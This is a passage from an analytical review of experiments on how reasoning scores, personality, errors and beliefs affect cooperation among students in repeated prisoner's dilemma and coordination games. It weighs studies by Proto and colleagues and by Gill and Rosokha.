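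A gap between two sorted groups doesn't reveal whether high scorers gain from each other's company or low scorers lose from theirs. Proto and colleagues therefore had another 110 students play in unsorted sessions, each with a wide range of scores. The table gives the difference between each kind of sorted session and the unsorted ones over the first 12 supergames, with standard errors in brackets:

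| Difference from unsorted sessions | High-score sessions | Low-score sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate, percentage points | −2 (5) | −14 (5) |
| Points per round | −0.4 (0.9) | −3.5 (0.9) |
| Points per round, for players with the same score | −1.5 (0.9) | −3.0 (0.9) |

The last row compares players with the same score in different groups. Those in low-score groups earned about 3 points less per round than those in mixed groups, or 3.9 points less when all supergames are included. Players in mixed sessions earned 38.6 points per round on average, so being placed in a low-score group reduced a player's earnings by 8 to 10 percent. Controlling for players' own scores reduced the estimated loss only from 3.5 points to 3.0, so most of the loss came from the other people in the session. This is much better evidence that partners' scores matter than the George Mason experiment could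 provide.

High scorers did not measurably benefit from playing only with each other, so sorting lowered cooperation overall. Averaged over the two kinds of group, the cooperation rate was about 8 percentage points lower than in the unsorted sessions, and players earned about 2 points less per round, even though the sorted students had slightly higher reasoning scores on average. Mixed groups apparently contained enough people who could establish cooperation, and the others eventually joined in.

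In an early version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) suggest that differences in cooperation between groups could magnify inequality, because people tend to associate with others like themselves. If the unsorted sessions are a guide, this would happen mainly because the lower-scoring groups lose from being sorted.

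The comparison with unsorted sessions is less reliable than the one between high- and low-score groups. Each high-score session was held on the same day as its low-score counterpart, but the unsorted sessions were held in 2016, more than two years after the sorted ones, with different students. Women made up 72 percent of these students, compared with 56 percent in the sorted sessions. The calculation also treats 240 players from 16 sessions as independent, which probably makes the standard errors too small.

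### Cooperation when the game may soon end

In a second treatment, another 110 sorted students played with the same payoffs but a continuation probability of 0.5, so the game was likely to end sooner. This raises the share of conditional cooperators needed for cooperation to break even from 16 to 38 percent. If high scorers were simply more willing to cooperate, they should have cooperated in this treatment too.

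In all four low-score sessions, cooperation fell from around 50 percent to very little. It also declined in two of the four high-score sessions. In a third, it was roughly stable according to the study's main text, or rose slightly according to its appendix. In the fourth, it rose until it was almost universal.

Proto and colleagues plot that last session separately and conclude that the other high-score groups behaved much like the low-score ones. They had already reported no difference in the 2014 version, when only two of these eight sessions had taken place. Setting a session aside because of its result is risky, and here it affects the conclusion. With the session included, high scorers cooperated 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for low scorers, and earned significantly more per round.

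But the more important finding, that high scorers were not unconditional cooperators, holds with or without the odd session. Even with that session included, they cooperated 39 percent of the time at δ = 0.5, compared with 69 percent at the longer horizon of δ = 0.75.

The odd session is also less strange than it looks, because both full cooperation and full defection are equilibria at δ = 0.5. The session had ten players, the fewest of any in the treatment, so each had nine possible partners. If three of the nine are conditional cooperators, their share is 33 percent and a selfish player should defect. If four are, the share is 44 percent and she should cooperate. In a group this small, one person's change of strategy can lead everyone else to change theirs.

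This treatment can't rule out that high scorers are kinder to people who help them, because someone with that preference would also stop cooperating after meeting enough defectors. Games in which two people can gain by working together but have no reason to cheat can help test this.

### Games with and without a temptation

Based on the prisoner's dilemma results, Proto and colleagues hypothesized that reasoning scores matter when a player can gain now by breaking a cooperative arrangement but will lose later. They then tested this in three other games, all with δ = 0.75 and new groups of students sorted by score.

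The stag hunt, which the George Mason students also played, offers no such gain. In the Warwick version, each player gets 48 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts it alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the partner does.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. They can coordinate in two ways, each of which gives 48 to a different player and 25 to the other. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns getting the 48, and a player who breaks the sequence lowers her own payoff.

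The third game adds a compromise to the Battle of the Sexes. If both players accept it, each gets 48. If one accepts and the other insists on her favorite outcome, the one who insists gets 52 and her partner gets 12. If both insist, each gets 10. As in the prisoner's dilemma, either player can gain a little by abandoning the compromise while the other still accepts it.

| Game (δ = 0.75) | Immediate effect of breaking the arrangement | Points per round, low-score groups | Points per round, high-score groups |
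|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | gain of 2 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Battle of the Sexes with compromise | gain of 4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Stag hunt | loss of 23 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | loss of 25 or 48 | 23.1 | 23.9 |

The high-score groups earned about 5 points more per round than the low-score groups in the two games with a temptation. In the other games they earned less than 1 point more, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the game with a compromise, both groups reached the compromise about equally often at first. It then became more common among high scorers and less common among low scorers, although the low scorers eventually caught up in one of the four pairs of sessions.

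The team attributes the difference to slips in which a player loses sight of a long-term plan and takes the immediate gain. They worked out this explanation before choosing this game, so the result is a real test of it.

The stag hunt is weaker evidence than it seems, because low scorers already chose stag 92 percent of the time, which left little room for high scorers, at 94 percent, to do better. A version in which low scorers chose stag only half the time would have been a better test.

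Still, the stag hunt results make it less likely that low scorers defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they fear being let down. Suppose a player hunts the stag until her partner fails to, and then switches to hares. Over an expected four rounds, she earns 192 points if her partner does the same and 75 if her partner only hunts hares, compared with 100 if she always hunts hares herself. Hunting the stag therefore earns more on average if more than about 21 percent (25/117) of the other players are willing to do it too, which is slightly above the 16 percent needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Low scorers hunted the stag almost every time despite this risk, so the temptation to defect seems to be the more important difference between the games.

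In the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, the two groups coordinated equally often, but high-score pairs took turns more often, by over 10 percentage points. Low-score pairs were more likely to repeat the same outcome, with the same player getting 48 each time. Taking turns is hard to arrange without talking, since the players have to coordinate once by luck and then both switch. Once pairs had started taking turns, high and low scorers kept it up about equally well.

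Reasoning ability may also help people find a more complicated solution, even when there is no temptation to resist. These pairs did not earn more in total, because a coordinated round pays the two players a combined 73 points whoever gets the larger share. They differed in how equally they divided the money, which a preference for fairness could also explain.

### Motives and personality

Among 526 people who played the prisoner's dilemma across treatments, the reasoning score did not significantly predict the first choice, which players made before seeing how anyone else behaved. A sizable effect remains possible, however, because the estimate was imprecise. The odds of cooperating were 2.6 times as high for the highest scorer as for the lowest (p = 0.16). High scorers did open with cooperation more often in later supergames, which suggests that much of the difference came from experience.

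The debriefing answers about doing the right thing (p = 0.74) and feeling nice (p = 0.24) are consistent with this, but the researchers asked these questions in only nine of the 16 sorted prisoner's dilemma sessions.

Sorting people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, gives a more informative comparison. If people with high reasoning scores cooperated because they were kinder, they should behave like agreeable people. Proto and colleagues sorted 114 students into more and less agreeable groups and had them play the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.75. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but cooperation rose in both kinds of group and the gap had mostly disappeared by the end.

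Sorting players by reasoning score produced the opposite pattern, with little difference in cooperation between the groups at the start and a large difference later. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence that kindness does not explain why high scorers cooperate more.

For the agreeableness result, the researchers left out one session in which cooperation collapsed early. Their text and timetable are inconsistent about whether it was a high- or low-agreeableness session. When they included every session, neither group's cooperation rate differed significantly from that of the unsorted players.

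The researchers also sorted 122 students by conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized, dutiful and careful. The more conscientious groups cooperated less, 59 percent of the time compared with 75 percent in the less conscientious groups. The difference was there from the first round.

Caution seems to be the reason. When the researchers broke the trait into its components, only cautiousness, the tendency to think before acting, significantly predicted cooperation. The most cautious players cooperated 34 to 40 percentage points less than the least cautious. Cautious people may defect to avoid the risk of cooperating while their partner defects, even though that risk is worth taking at δ = 0.75.

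The published abstract calls the effects of both personality traits "transitory", which fits agreeableness better than conscientiousness. Three of the four less conscientious groups ended close to full cooperation and the fourth just below 80 percent. The more conscientious groups generally cooperated less, and one finished below 40 percent. The less conscientious groups earned 4.5 points more per round, almost as large as the 5.3-point gap between players with high and low reasoning scores.

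However, the less conscientious students were also less agreeable, less open to new experience and more anxious. They scored about one point higher on the reasoning test, though this difference was not statistically significant. The single session with very low cooperation also accounts for part of the gap. The effect of caution is therefore less certain than the effect of reasoning scores, but it does not appear to be small or temporary.

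### From student groups to societies

In an LSE Business Review blog post, the researchers draw a much broader conclusion from these results. They write that intelligent people are "the primary condition for a socially cohesive, cooperative society", and that warm feelings and good norms have only a small, temporary effect. They also suggest that developing children's cognitive ability could make society more cooperative.

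The experiment changed who played with whom, but not anyone's ability. The loss from joining a low-score group is evidence that groupmates matter, but it doesn't show which of their qualities is responsible. High scorers may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as patience or the kind of schooling they had. To find out whether better reasoning would make people more cooperative, researchers would have to improve some people's reasoning and then watch them play.

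The students' scores also covered a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 6.1 in the British sample used to standardize the test. The British figure is adjusted because that sample was given more puzzles. The Warwick students also had much less time, so the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. A wider range of ability might produce larger differences, but people outside universities may also have different expectations of strangers, as the comparison of northern and southern Italy suggests.

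Even within the experiment, ability does not appear to be the primary condition for cooperation. Low-score groups cooperated almost perfectly in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, reducing the continuation probability from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered high scorers' cooperation by 30 percentage points, slightly more than the 26-point gap between high and low scorers at 0.75.

The claim about norms has the least support, because the researchers used conscientiousness, a trait of individuals, to represent norms, which are rules that people share and expect others to follow. The players could not talk, choose partners, build a reputation or punish anyone except by defecting, and these conditions were the same in every treatment. The experiment therefore could not measure how much shared rules or institutions might have helped the low-score groups.

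## Do players with higher scores make fewer mistakes in carrying out a strategy?

At Warwick, the low-score groups earned clearly less only in games where a player could make a small immediate gain by breaking a cooperative arrangement. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos think this is because lower scorers make more implementation errors, which are moves that depart from the strategy a player is following. For example, a player may intend to cooperate for as long as her partner does, but defect when she notices that it would earn her 50 points instead of 48. On this view, high scorers cooperate more because they make fewer of these errors, and their motives could be the same as everyone else's.

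### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

The idea comes from the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues (2008), who studied what they call goal neglect, where a person can state a rule correctly but still doesn't follow it. In one of their tasks, as Proto and colleagues describe it, people see a series of pairs such as "A, 7" and "S, M". They start by reading out any letter on the right and skipping the numbers. Now and then a plus sign appears, which means carry on, or a minus sign, which means switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores tended to ignore the sign, even when they could explain what it meant.

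Duncan's team found that neglect depended on how complicated the full instructions were, including rules that people did not need at the time. Neglect did not increase when one part of the task became more demanding from moment to moment.

This makes the prisoner's dilemma slightly awkward for studying goal neglect, because the rules are short and conditional cooperation takes one sentence to explain. Duncan also gave people the rule, so he knew when they had broken it. In a repeated game, players choose their own strategies, and researchers have to use the same choices to infer both what a player meant to do and whether she did it.

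### Which moves count as errors?

Proto and colleagues count a defection as an error if it comes right after a round in which both players cooperated. If the partner is using Grim, continuing to cooperate is worth 48 points per round and defecting is worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 25 = 31.25, so the error lowers the player's payoff by 16.75 points per round.

A partner using Tit-for-Tat would forgive her if she went back to cooperating, but she would still gain only 2 points now and lose 36 in the next round, if there is one. Defecting is worthwhile only against a partner who never punishes, and a player who thought she had one should have defected from the start.

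The team's model of these errors has a simple form:

Pr(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(λc))

Here *c* is the number of points a player loses by making the error, and λ is her precision, which in the model can rise with her reasoning score. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random and is wrong half the time. At λ = 0.2, she makes the error about 3 percent of the time when it would lose her 16.75 points, and about 27 percent of the time when it would lose her 5 points.

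The researchers estimated how errors varied with reasoning scores in all four games. In the stag hunt and the game with a compromise, an error means abandoning the arrangement right after both players kept to it. In the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, it means failing to switch after the pair has started taking turns.

| Game (δ = 0.75) | Cost of an error, points per round | Error rate | Effect of reasoning score (standard error) |
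|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 16.75 | 2.5% | −5.3 (1.0) |
| Battle of the Sexes with compromise | 13.1 | 7.4% | −6.1 (1.7) |
| Stag hunt | 23 | 0.8% | −1.7 (3.3) |
| Battle of the Sexes | 16.1 | 1.9% | −3.3 (1.8) |

The last column gives the change in the log-odds of an error from the lowest to the highest scorer, controlling for personality, risk attitude, age and sex. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who score a tenth of the range higher have about 41 percent lower odds of an error.

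Higher scorers clearly made fewer errors in the two games with a temptation. The evidence that scores don't matter in the other two, the Battle of the Sexes and the stag hunt, is much weaker. The team describes both estimates as insignificant, but its table marks the Battle of the Sexes estimate as significant at the 10 percent level. The stag hunt estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as in the prisoner's dilemma.

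The model fits the average error rates quite well, and a single λ of about 0.2 roughly reproduces all four. Players made errors least often where errors reduced their payoffs most, and most often where errors reduced them least.

The effect of reasoning scores fits the simple formula less well. If a higher score raised λ by the same amount in every game, it should matter most in the stag hunt, where errors reduce payoffs most, and least in the game with a compromise. The estimates show the opposite. The researchers acknowledge this and use a more general model that lets the effect of ability differ when there is a temptation. Such a difference is consistent with their account of goal neglect, but the simple formula does not predict it.

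### Losing track and choosing the wrong action

Using the Heidelberg data, Proto and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of error. They treat a strategy as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Grim, for example, has a cooperating state and a punishing state. After each round, a player can make a mistake in working out which state she should be in, or in then choosing the action that goes with it.

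An error in transition means losing track of where one is in the plan, for instance by starting to punish a partner who has done nothing wrong. An error in action means keeping track of the plan but choosing the wrong move. The team attributes errors in transition mainly to working memory, and errors in action to carelessness or inattention.

To estimate how often each happened, they divided every player's supergames into blocks of five. For each block they worked out which of four strategies (Always Defect, Grim, Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate) best fitted the player's choices, allowing for both kinds of error. These are the rates for players in the sorted sessions:

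| Probability of error | High-score sessions | Low-score sessions |
|---|---|---|
| In action, first 20 supergames | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| In action, later supergames | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| In transition, first 20 supergames | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| In transition, later supergames | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Across all the Heidelberg sessions, players with an IQ 10 points higher made errors in action about 1.1 percentage points less often and errors in transition about 0.5 points less often. Only the difference in transition errors is significant at the 5 percent level.

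Practice more than halved the rate of wrong actions in both groups. High scorers also got much better at keeping track of their plan, but low scorers hardly improved at this. That difference would be expected if low scorers were held back by working memory, although the game required little of it. After each round, the screen showed players their own choice and their partner's, which is all a Tit-for-Tat player needs to know. A Grim player also has to remember whether anyone defected earlier in the supergame.

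These error rates depend on the researchers' guess about each player's strategy. If a player changes strategy partway through a block, the method will count some of her deliberate choices as errors. The researchers acknowledge this and report similar results with blocks of three supergames. But cooperation took longer to become established in the low-score groups, so some of their apparent errors may have been experiments or changes of strategy.

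Error rates also depended on who else was in the group. Low scorers chose the wrong action 7.1 percent of the time when grouped with other low scorers and 4.2 percent of the time in mixed groups, so the tendency to make errors is not simply a fixed trait of the player.

### How much cooperation can a few slips destroy?

Suppose two players both use Grim, and each defects by mistake with probability ε in each round. The probability that neither makes a mistake in a given round is q = (1−ε)². After one mistake, both defect for the rest of the supergame, so both cooperate in round *n* only if neither has made a mistake in the first *n* rounds, which has probability qⁿ.

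The supergame reaches round *n* with probability δⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of jointly cooperative rounds is therefore

q + δq² + δ²q³ + … = q / (1−δq).

Dividing by the average length of a supergame, 1/(1−δ) rounds, gives the expected share of jointly cooperative rounds over many supergames:

(1−δ)q / (1−δq).

If both players always intend to cooperate but each slips 1 percent of the time, the share of joint cooperation at δ = 0.75 is about 92 percent. If each slips 5 percent of the time, it falls to about 70 percent. At δ = 0.5, a 5 percent slip rate leaves the share at 82 percent, because supergames are shorter and each slip affects fewer later rounds.

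The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of the Heidelberg gap slips could explain. With the action error rates for the first 20 supergames, it predicts joint cooperation of about 75 percent among high scorers and 55 percent among low scorers, a gap of 20 points. With the later rates, it predicts 89 and 76 percent, a gap of 13 points. The actual gap in cooperation rates was about 32 points in the first 20 supergames and 28 points later. Joint cooperation rates and cooperation rates are not quite the same measure, but slips alone probably leave a good part of the difference unexplained. Low scorers also appeared to use Always Defect much more often, in 29 percent of blocks compared with 6 percent for high scorers.

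The calculation assumes that everyone uses Grim, that slips are independent and equally likely in every round, and that nobody loses track of the plan or cooperates by mistake. If both players used Tit-for-Tat, one slip would make them take turns defecting until another slip either restored joint cooperation or led both to defect. More forgiving strategies would restore cooperation sooner. Players who encounter many slips may switch to harsher strategies, which would lower cooperation further.

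### Giving players something else to remember

Experimenters can test whether limited memory changes how people play by giving players a second task that uses up some of their memory. In 1998, Milinski and Wedekind had some players play a matching-pairs card game between rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, these players remembered earlier rounds less well and were less likely to use a strategy called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

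A player using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats her last move if it paid well and changes it if it didn't, so she has to keep track of both her own move and her partner's. Players given the card game as an extra task more often used a generous form of Tit-for-Tat, which depends only on the partner's recent behavior. Those who used Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperated more and earned more. But the researchers did not choose who used which strategy, so the evidence that the strategy caused more cooperation is weaker than the evidence that the card game caused simpler play.

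The card game also made people do two things at once, which might have distracted them regardless of its effect on their memory. Psychologists in Berlin later tried to separate these effects in three small experiments, with 15 to 19 people in each. Participants played against a computer that usually copied their previous move. Watching for a particular letter between rounds had no clear effect on how they responded to the computer, and neither did holding six or ten digits in mind. But when they had to compare each new letter with the one before, they no longer adjusted their choices to the computer's last move.

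The difficulty thus seems to come from constantly updating memory, which a player must also do to keep her place in a strategy. However, the people who had to compare letters became *more* likely to cooperate after a defection, whereas the typical error at Warwick was to defect after cooperation. A memory burden can explain why people lose track of what their partner did, but not why low scorers so often err by taking the immediate gain.

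More memory does not always lead to more cooperation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied working-memory capacity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation was highest when memory was limited (*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*). However, Duffy and Smith found that players with less to remember responded better to earlier outcomes, though in a game with a known last round.

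### Are some of the errors deliberate?

A player who defects after joint cooperation may be guessing that the supergame is about to end and trying to exploit her partner before it does. *Facing the Grim Truth* calls this "sniping" and suggests that some of the errors in the Warwick data may be attempts at it.

In one experiment, people played 24 supergames against a computer that they knew used Grim. The continuation probability varied from 0.1 to 0.7. To maximize expected earnings, players should have cooperated throughout a supergame if the probability was above 0.5 and defected throughout if it was below. People often made the mistake of cooperating at first and defecting later, and those with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to do so.

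Cooperating after having defected is much harder to justify as a gamble, because a computer using Grim defects in every round after the player's first defection. Fifty-two percent of players made this error at least once, and 24 percent made it in at least three of the 17 supergames where it was possible. Higher scorers made it less often, which supports the link between ability and errors.

Deliberate sniping could explain the Warwick result only if low scorers did more of it. If high scorers sniped more, counting sniping as an error would have made them look more error-prone than they were, which would have hidden part of the link between ability and errors.

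Sniping was also much less attractive at Warwick. In the game against the computer, a player who defected on a cooperator gained 45 points and lost 45 in every later round. At δ = 0.7, this is worth doing if she is more than 70 percent sure that the current round is the last, assuming that the supergame would otherwise continue as usual. At Warwick, she gained 2 points and lost 23 in every later round, so against a partner using Grim she would have to be about 98 percent sure. The true probability that a round was the last was 25 percent, so a Warwick player who sniped was still making a mistake, but one of judgment rather than attention.

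Personality scores hint that some of these defections were deliberate. More conscientious players made far fewer errors in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a successful arrangement, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If carelessness caused most defections after joint cooperation, conscientious players should have made fewer errors there too.

The time people took to choose is less informative. High scorers took longer to defect than to cooperate, while low scorers took about the same time for both. Proto and colleagues conclude that cooperation had become the default for high scorers, who defected only after some thought. But these times include defections that punished a partner, which are not slips. A better way to rule out slips is to have players choose a strategy and let a computer carry it out.

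### Are lower scorers just less patient?

Impatience would produce much the same pattern as goal neglect. An impatient player gives less weight to later losses, so she should be tempted to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where she loses points immediately if she breaks the arrangement. Comparing the four games therefore can't separate the two explanations, and the Warwick team did not measure patience. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that people with higher cognitive ability tend to be more patient.

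Taken literally, though, this explanation would require extreme impatience. With a partner who uses Grim, cooperating is worthwhile if the future has a weight of at least 0.08. Since δ is already 0.75, a player would have to value a point in the next round at less than 11 percent of a point now (0.08/0.75) before defecting became worthwhile. The next round was usually seconds away, and players collected the money from both rounds at the end of the session.

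People's general patience may still affect how they play in the laboratory. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, players who described themselves as more patient cooperated more, but only if they had low cognitive reflection scores. High scorers responded more strongly to the actual continuation probability, and their patience made no difference. The researchers suggest that people who find it harder to work out the best choice fall back on their usual habits. If so, patience matters partly because people differ in ability, so the explanations based on patience and ability overlap.

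Other experiments give mixed results. Harris and Madden (2002) had people play 40 rounds for money against a computer using Tit-for-Tat and found that impatient players defected more. In the unpaid experiment by Yi and colleagues, people who were more impatient about losses cooperated more with a similar opponent.

The George Mason experiment provides the most direct comparison, because the researchers measured reasoning and patience in the same students. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair's reasoning score predicted joint cooperation, but its patience did not. In the stag hunt, more patient pairs coordinated on stag more often, while reasoning scores did not predict coordination. If high scorers cooperated because they were patient, patience should have predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where players had an immediate gain to resist.

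This counts against impatience as the main explanation, but the patience test involved delays of several days. Someone willing to wait a week for more money may still find it hard to pass up an extra 50 cents in the current round.

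## Do players with higher scores choose strategies and predict others better?

Mistakes in carrying out a strategy seem to explain only about half the gap in cooperation between the high- and low-score groups in Heidelberg. Higher scorers may also cooperate more because they choose better strategies.

Proto and colleagues suggested from the start that ability widens the range of strategies a person can think of. Anyone can think of Always Defect, but it takes more thought to devise a plan such as punishing a defection for three rounds and forgiving it only after three cooperative ones. They doubted this would matter much among university students playing such simple games, where the profitable arrangement is easy to spot.

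Choosing a good strategy also requires predicting what others will do. At δ = 0.75, a selfish player is right to choose Always Defect if she thinks fewer than 16 percent of the others are conditional cooperators. So someone who always defects may have misjudged the other players, or judged them correctly but failed to work out the best response.

### Did each group play its best reply?

A player's best reply is the strategy that earns the most against the mix of strategies the others are using. To find out how often the Warwick students played theirs, Proto and colleagues estimated how many people in each group used each of six strategies in the last five supergames. They treated four of these as a single option, conditional cooperation, and compared it with Always Defect and Always Cooperate. (This assumes that all four do equally well. That is true of Grim and Tit-for-Tat, but the other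 two lose more to a defector.)

At δ = 0.75, conditional cooperation was the best reply in both kinds of group. In the high-score groups it earned 46.9 points per round, compared with 32.7 for Always Defect, and 87 percent of players used it. In the low-score groups it earned 36.4 points, against 29.0 for Always Defect, but only 53 percent of players used it. Another 44 percent always defected, which was the worst of the three options.

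At δ = 0.5, Always Defect was the best reply in the low-score groups, where 77 percent of players chose it. It earned 27.9 points, compared with 25.2 for conditional cooperation. In the high-score groups, conditional cooperation was the best reply, and 40 percent of players chose it. The others lost almost nothing, since conditional cooperation earned 30.2 points and Always Defect earned 30.0.

This near-tie results partly from averaging. The 40 percent share of conditional cooperators is just above the break-even share of 38 percent, but it combines the one session that became almost fully cooperative with others where cooperation was much lower. Few players faced the close to break-even mix used in the calculation.

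High scorers also played more supergames in the 45 minutes available, so they had more practice by the end. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for five supergames at a point where both groups had played a similar number of rounds:

| Group | Best reply at equal experience | Share playing it | Share using Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score, δ = 0.75 | Conditional cooperation | 74% | 21% |
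| Low-score, δ = 0.75 | Conditional cooperation | 50% | 43% |
| High-score, δ = 0.5 | Always Defect | 62% | 62% |
| Low-score, δ = 0.5 | Always Defect | 74% | 74% |

At δ = 0.75, high scorers were still much more likely to play the best reply, so extra practice can't explain the whole difference. At δ = 0.5, low scorers played it more often. They may have understood the shorter game just as well as high scorers did, or they may have been more inclined to defect in both games.

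Even at the longer horizon, the comparison doesn't prove that high scorers are better at choosing strategies, because their mistakes were also easier to notice. At equal experience, a player who always defected earned about 12 points per round less than the best reply would have earned in a high-score group, but only about 7 less in a low-score group. People tend to learn faster when their mistakes lose them more points. Players also had to learn which strategies the rest of their group was using from their own partners' moves, since nobody told them.

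### A better choice or a better group?

At equal experience and δ = 0.75, players earned an average of 39.9 points per round in the high-score groups and 33.6 in the low-score groups. A single player in a low-score group who chose among strategies in the same proportions as the high scorers would earn about 35.2 points, or 1.6 more than the group's average. By this measure, about a quarter of the 6.3-point gap comes from the player's own choice of strategy and the rest from the people she plays with.

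Proto and colleagues measure the effect of the group by comparing the best reply's payoff in each. The best reply earned 42.4 points in the high-score groups and 36.8 in the low-score groups, so even a player who always played it would have earned 5.6 points less among low scorers. This fits the comparison with the unsorted sessions, in which most of the loss from joining a low-score group remained after controlling for players' own scores.

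However, everyone in a group chooses a strategy, and each choice also affects the partner's earnings. When a player facing a conditional cooperator switches from Always Defect to conditional cooperation, her own earnings rise by about 17 points per round and her partner's by about 26. So a small difference in how well people choose could still explain much of the difference between groups, even though it has little direct effect on each person's own income.

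### What players expect of each other

In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022; journal version 2024), Gill and Rosokha asked players what they expected their partners to do, which the Warwick researchers had not done. The experiment involved 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 supergames at δ = 0.75. Joint cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, and the other payoffs were the same as at Warwick.

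At the start of each supergame, players picked one of ten strategies, and a computer played it for them in every round. Three of the strategies defect in the first round: Always Defect and variants of Grim and Tit-for-Tat. A fourth chooses at random in every round. The other six cooperate in the first round and range from Grim to Always Cooperate, including two that tolerate a single defection.

Before meeting any partners, the students took the matrix test and trained for the game. They played ten practice supergames against themselves, read descriptions of the strategies for three minutes, and then had five minutes to try out pairs of strategies against each other. They tested 16 pairs on average.

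In the first and last supergames, after choosing a strategy, players also had to estimate how likely their partner was to choose each of the ten strategies. They earned up to 400 points ($2), depending on their accuracy. A player who put 100 percent on one strategy received 400 points if she was right and nothing if she was wrong, while a player who put 10 percent on each received 220 points whatever her partner chose. The formula is designed so that players earn the most on average by reporting what they really think.

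Average forecasts in the first supergame were quite accurate, although nobody had played against anyone else yet. The main error was expecting too much cooperation when it paid only 32 points. Players' own strategies also responded more strongly to the payoffs than their forecasts did, as if they expected others to care less about the money than they did. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) likewise found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that players' beliefs about a partner's next action were generally accurate, apart from some early pessimism in games with no known end.

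Working out the best reply was harder. Only 25 percent of the Purdue students chose the strategy that would earn the most if their own forecast was correct. But half chose one that would earn within about 3 percent of the maximum, so most of the mistakes would have reduced earnings only slightly.

Players' forecasts were closely related to how cooperative their strategies were, accounting for 36 percent of the variation in the first supergame. Adding the payoff for joint cooperation, reasoning scores, personality and demographics raised this to only about 45 percent. Sixty percent of players thought there was at most a one in five chance that their partner had picked the same strategy as them, though some players may have assumed that others would choose as they did.

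Reasoning scores did not predict cooperation in this experiment. In the final supergame, once players had some experience, those with higher scores predicted others somewhat more accurately.

How players learned from their partners also depended on how trusting they were. More trusting players responded more strongly to cooperative partners than to uncooperative ones, and less trusting players did the reverse. In computer simulations based on these results, groups of trusting players reached high cooperation and groups of distrustful players reached low cooperation. Trust was almost unrelated to reasoning scores, so groups can diverge much as the Warwick groups did without differing in ability. This divergence may not last as long among real players as in the simulations, because when the Warwick team sorted people by agreeableness, which includes trust, the gap between the groups had mostly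 disappeared by the end.

### Levels of reasoning

In 2026, Gill and Rosokha used the same data to examine how players formed their forecasts. They applied level-k reasoning, a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The standard example is a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player assumes the others choose at random and will average about 50, so picks 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33, so picks 22.

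Most studies that measure reasoning this way have found that people with higher cognitive ability reason at higher levels, although Georganas and colleagues (2015) found mostly null results. Gill and Prowse (2016) found that people with higher cognitive test scores moved faster towards the equilibrium of a repeated guessing game, in which everyone picks zero.

Gill and Rosokha apply the model to whole strategies, because it can't distinguish between players at level 1 and above in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection dominates and they all defect. A level-0 player picks one of the ten strategies at random, and a level-1 player chooses the best reply to that. Her best reply is Always Defect when joint cooperation earns each player 32 points, and a lenient version of Grim, which punishes only after two defections in a row, when it earns them 48. A level-2 player expects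 to meet level-1 players, so she expects mostly defection at 32 points and mostly cooperation at 48.

A player's strategy alone does not identify her level. At 32 points, a level-1 player would choose Always Defect because she expects random play, and a level-2 player would choose it because she expects defection. The researchers therefore required a player's forecast and strategy to fit the same level. They allowed her to lose up to about 11 or 12 percent of the possible payoff on each, because that margin let them assign the most people to exactly one level.

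| Players who fit | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Both | 35% | 26% |
| Neither | 31% | 34% |

Among players who fit only one level, those whose reasoning score was one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 (standard error 2.6 points). The estimate ranges from 4.5 to 14 points depending on how strictly the researchers define the levels, but it is always statistically significant.

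Experience mattered more than ability. Players were 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last supergame than in the first, a larger difference than that associated with two standard deviations of ability. Higher scorers showed no sign of moving up faster than others.

A player counts as level 1 if she thinks all ten strategies are about equally likely. In the first supergame, 187 of the 394 players gave forecasts close to this. Some may have expected random play, but others may have had no idea what to expect or not wanted to think about it. Giving 10 percent to each strategy was easy and guaranteed 220 points. The link with reasoning scores may therefore partly reflect players' willingness to commit to a forecast, as well as how many steps ahead they could think.

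### What did deeper reasoning do at different payoffs?

To compare behavior at each payoff, Gill and Rosokha needed larger groups. They took the players who fit both levels and assigned each to the level that her forecast fit more closely. The table gives the share in each group who chose a strategy that opens with defection in the first supergame (adding up rounded figures for the three strategies):

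| Points for joint cooperation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76% | 99% | 33% |
| 40 | 32% | 53% | 76% |
| 48 | 2% | 0% | 73% |

At 32 points, 84 percent of level-2 players chose Always Defect. At the middle payoff, level-2 players defected more often than level-1 players, and the difference had grown by the last supergame, when 50 percent of level-2 players and 14 percent of level-1 players opened with defection. At 48 points, no level-2 player chose a strategy that opens with defection. Thinking a step further thus made people less cooperative at 32 points and at the middle payoff, but hardly changed their opening move at 48 points.

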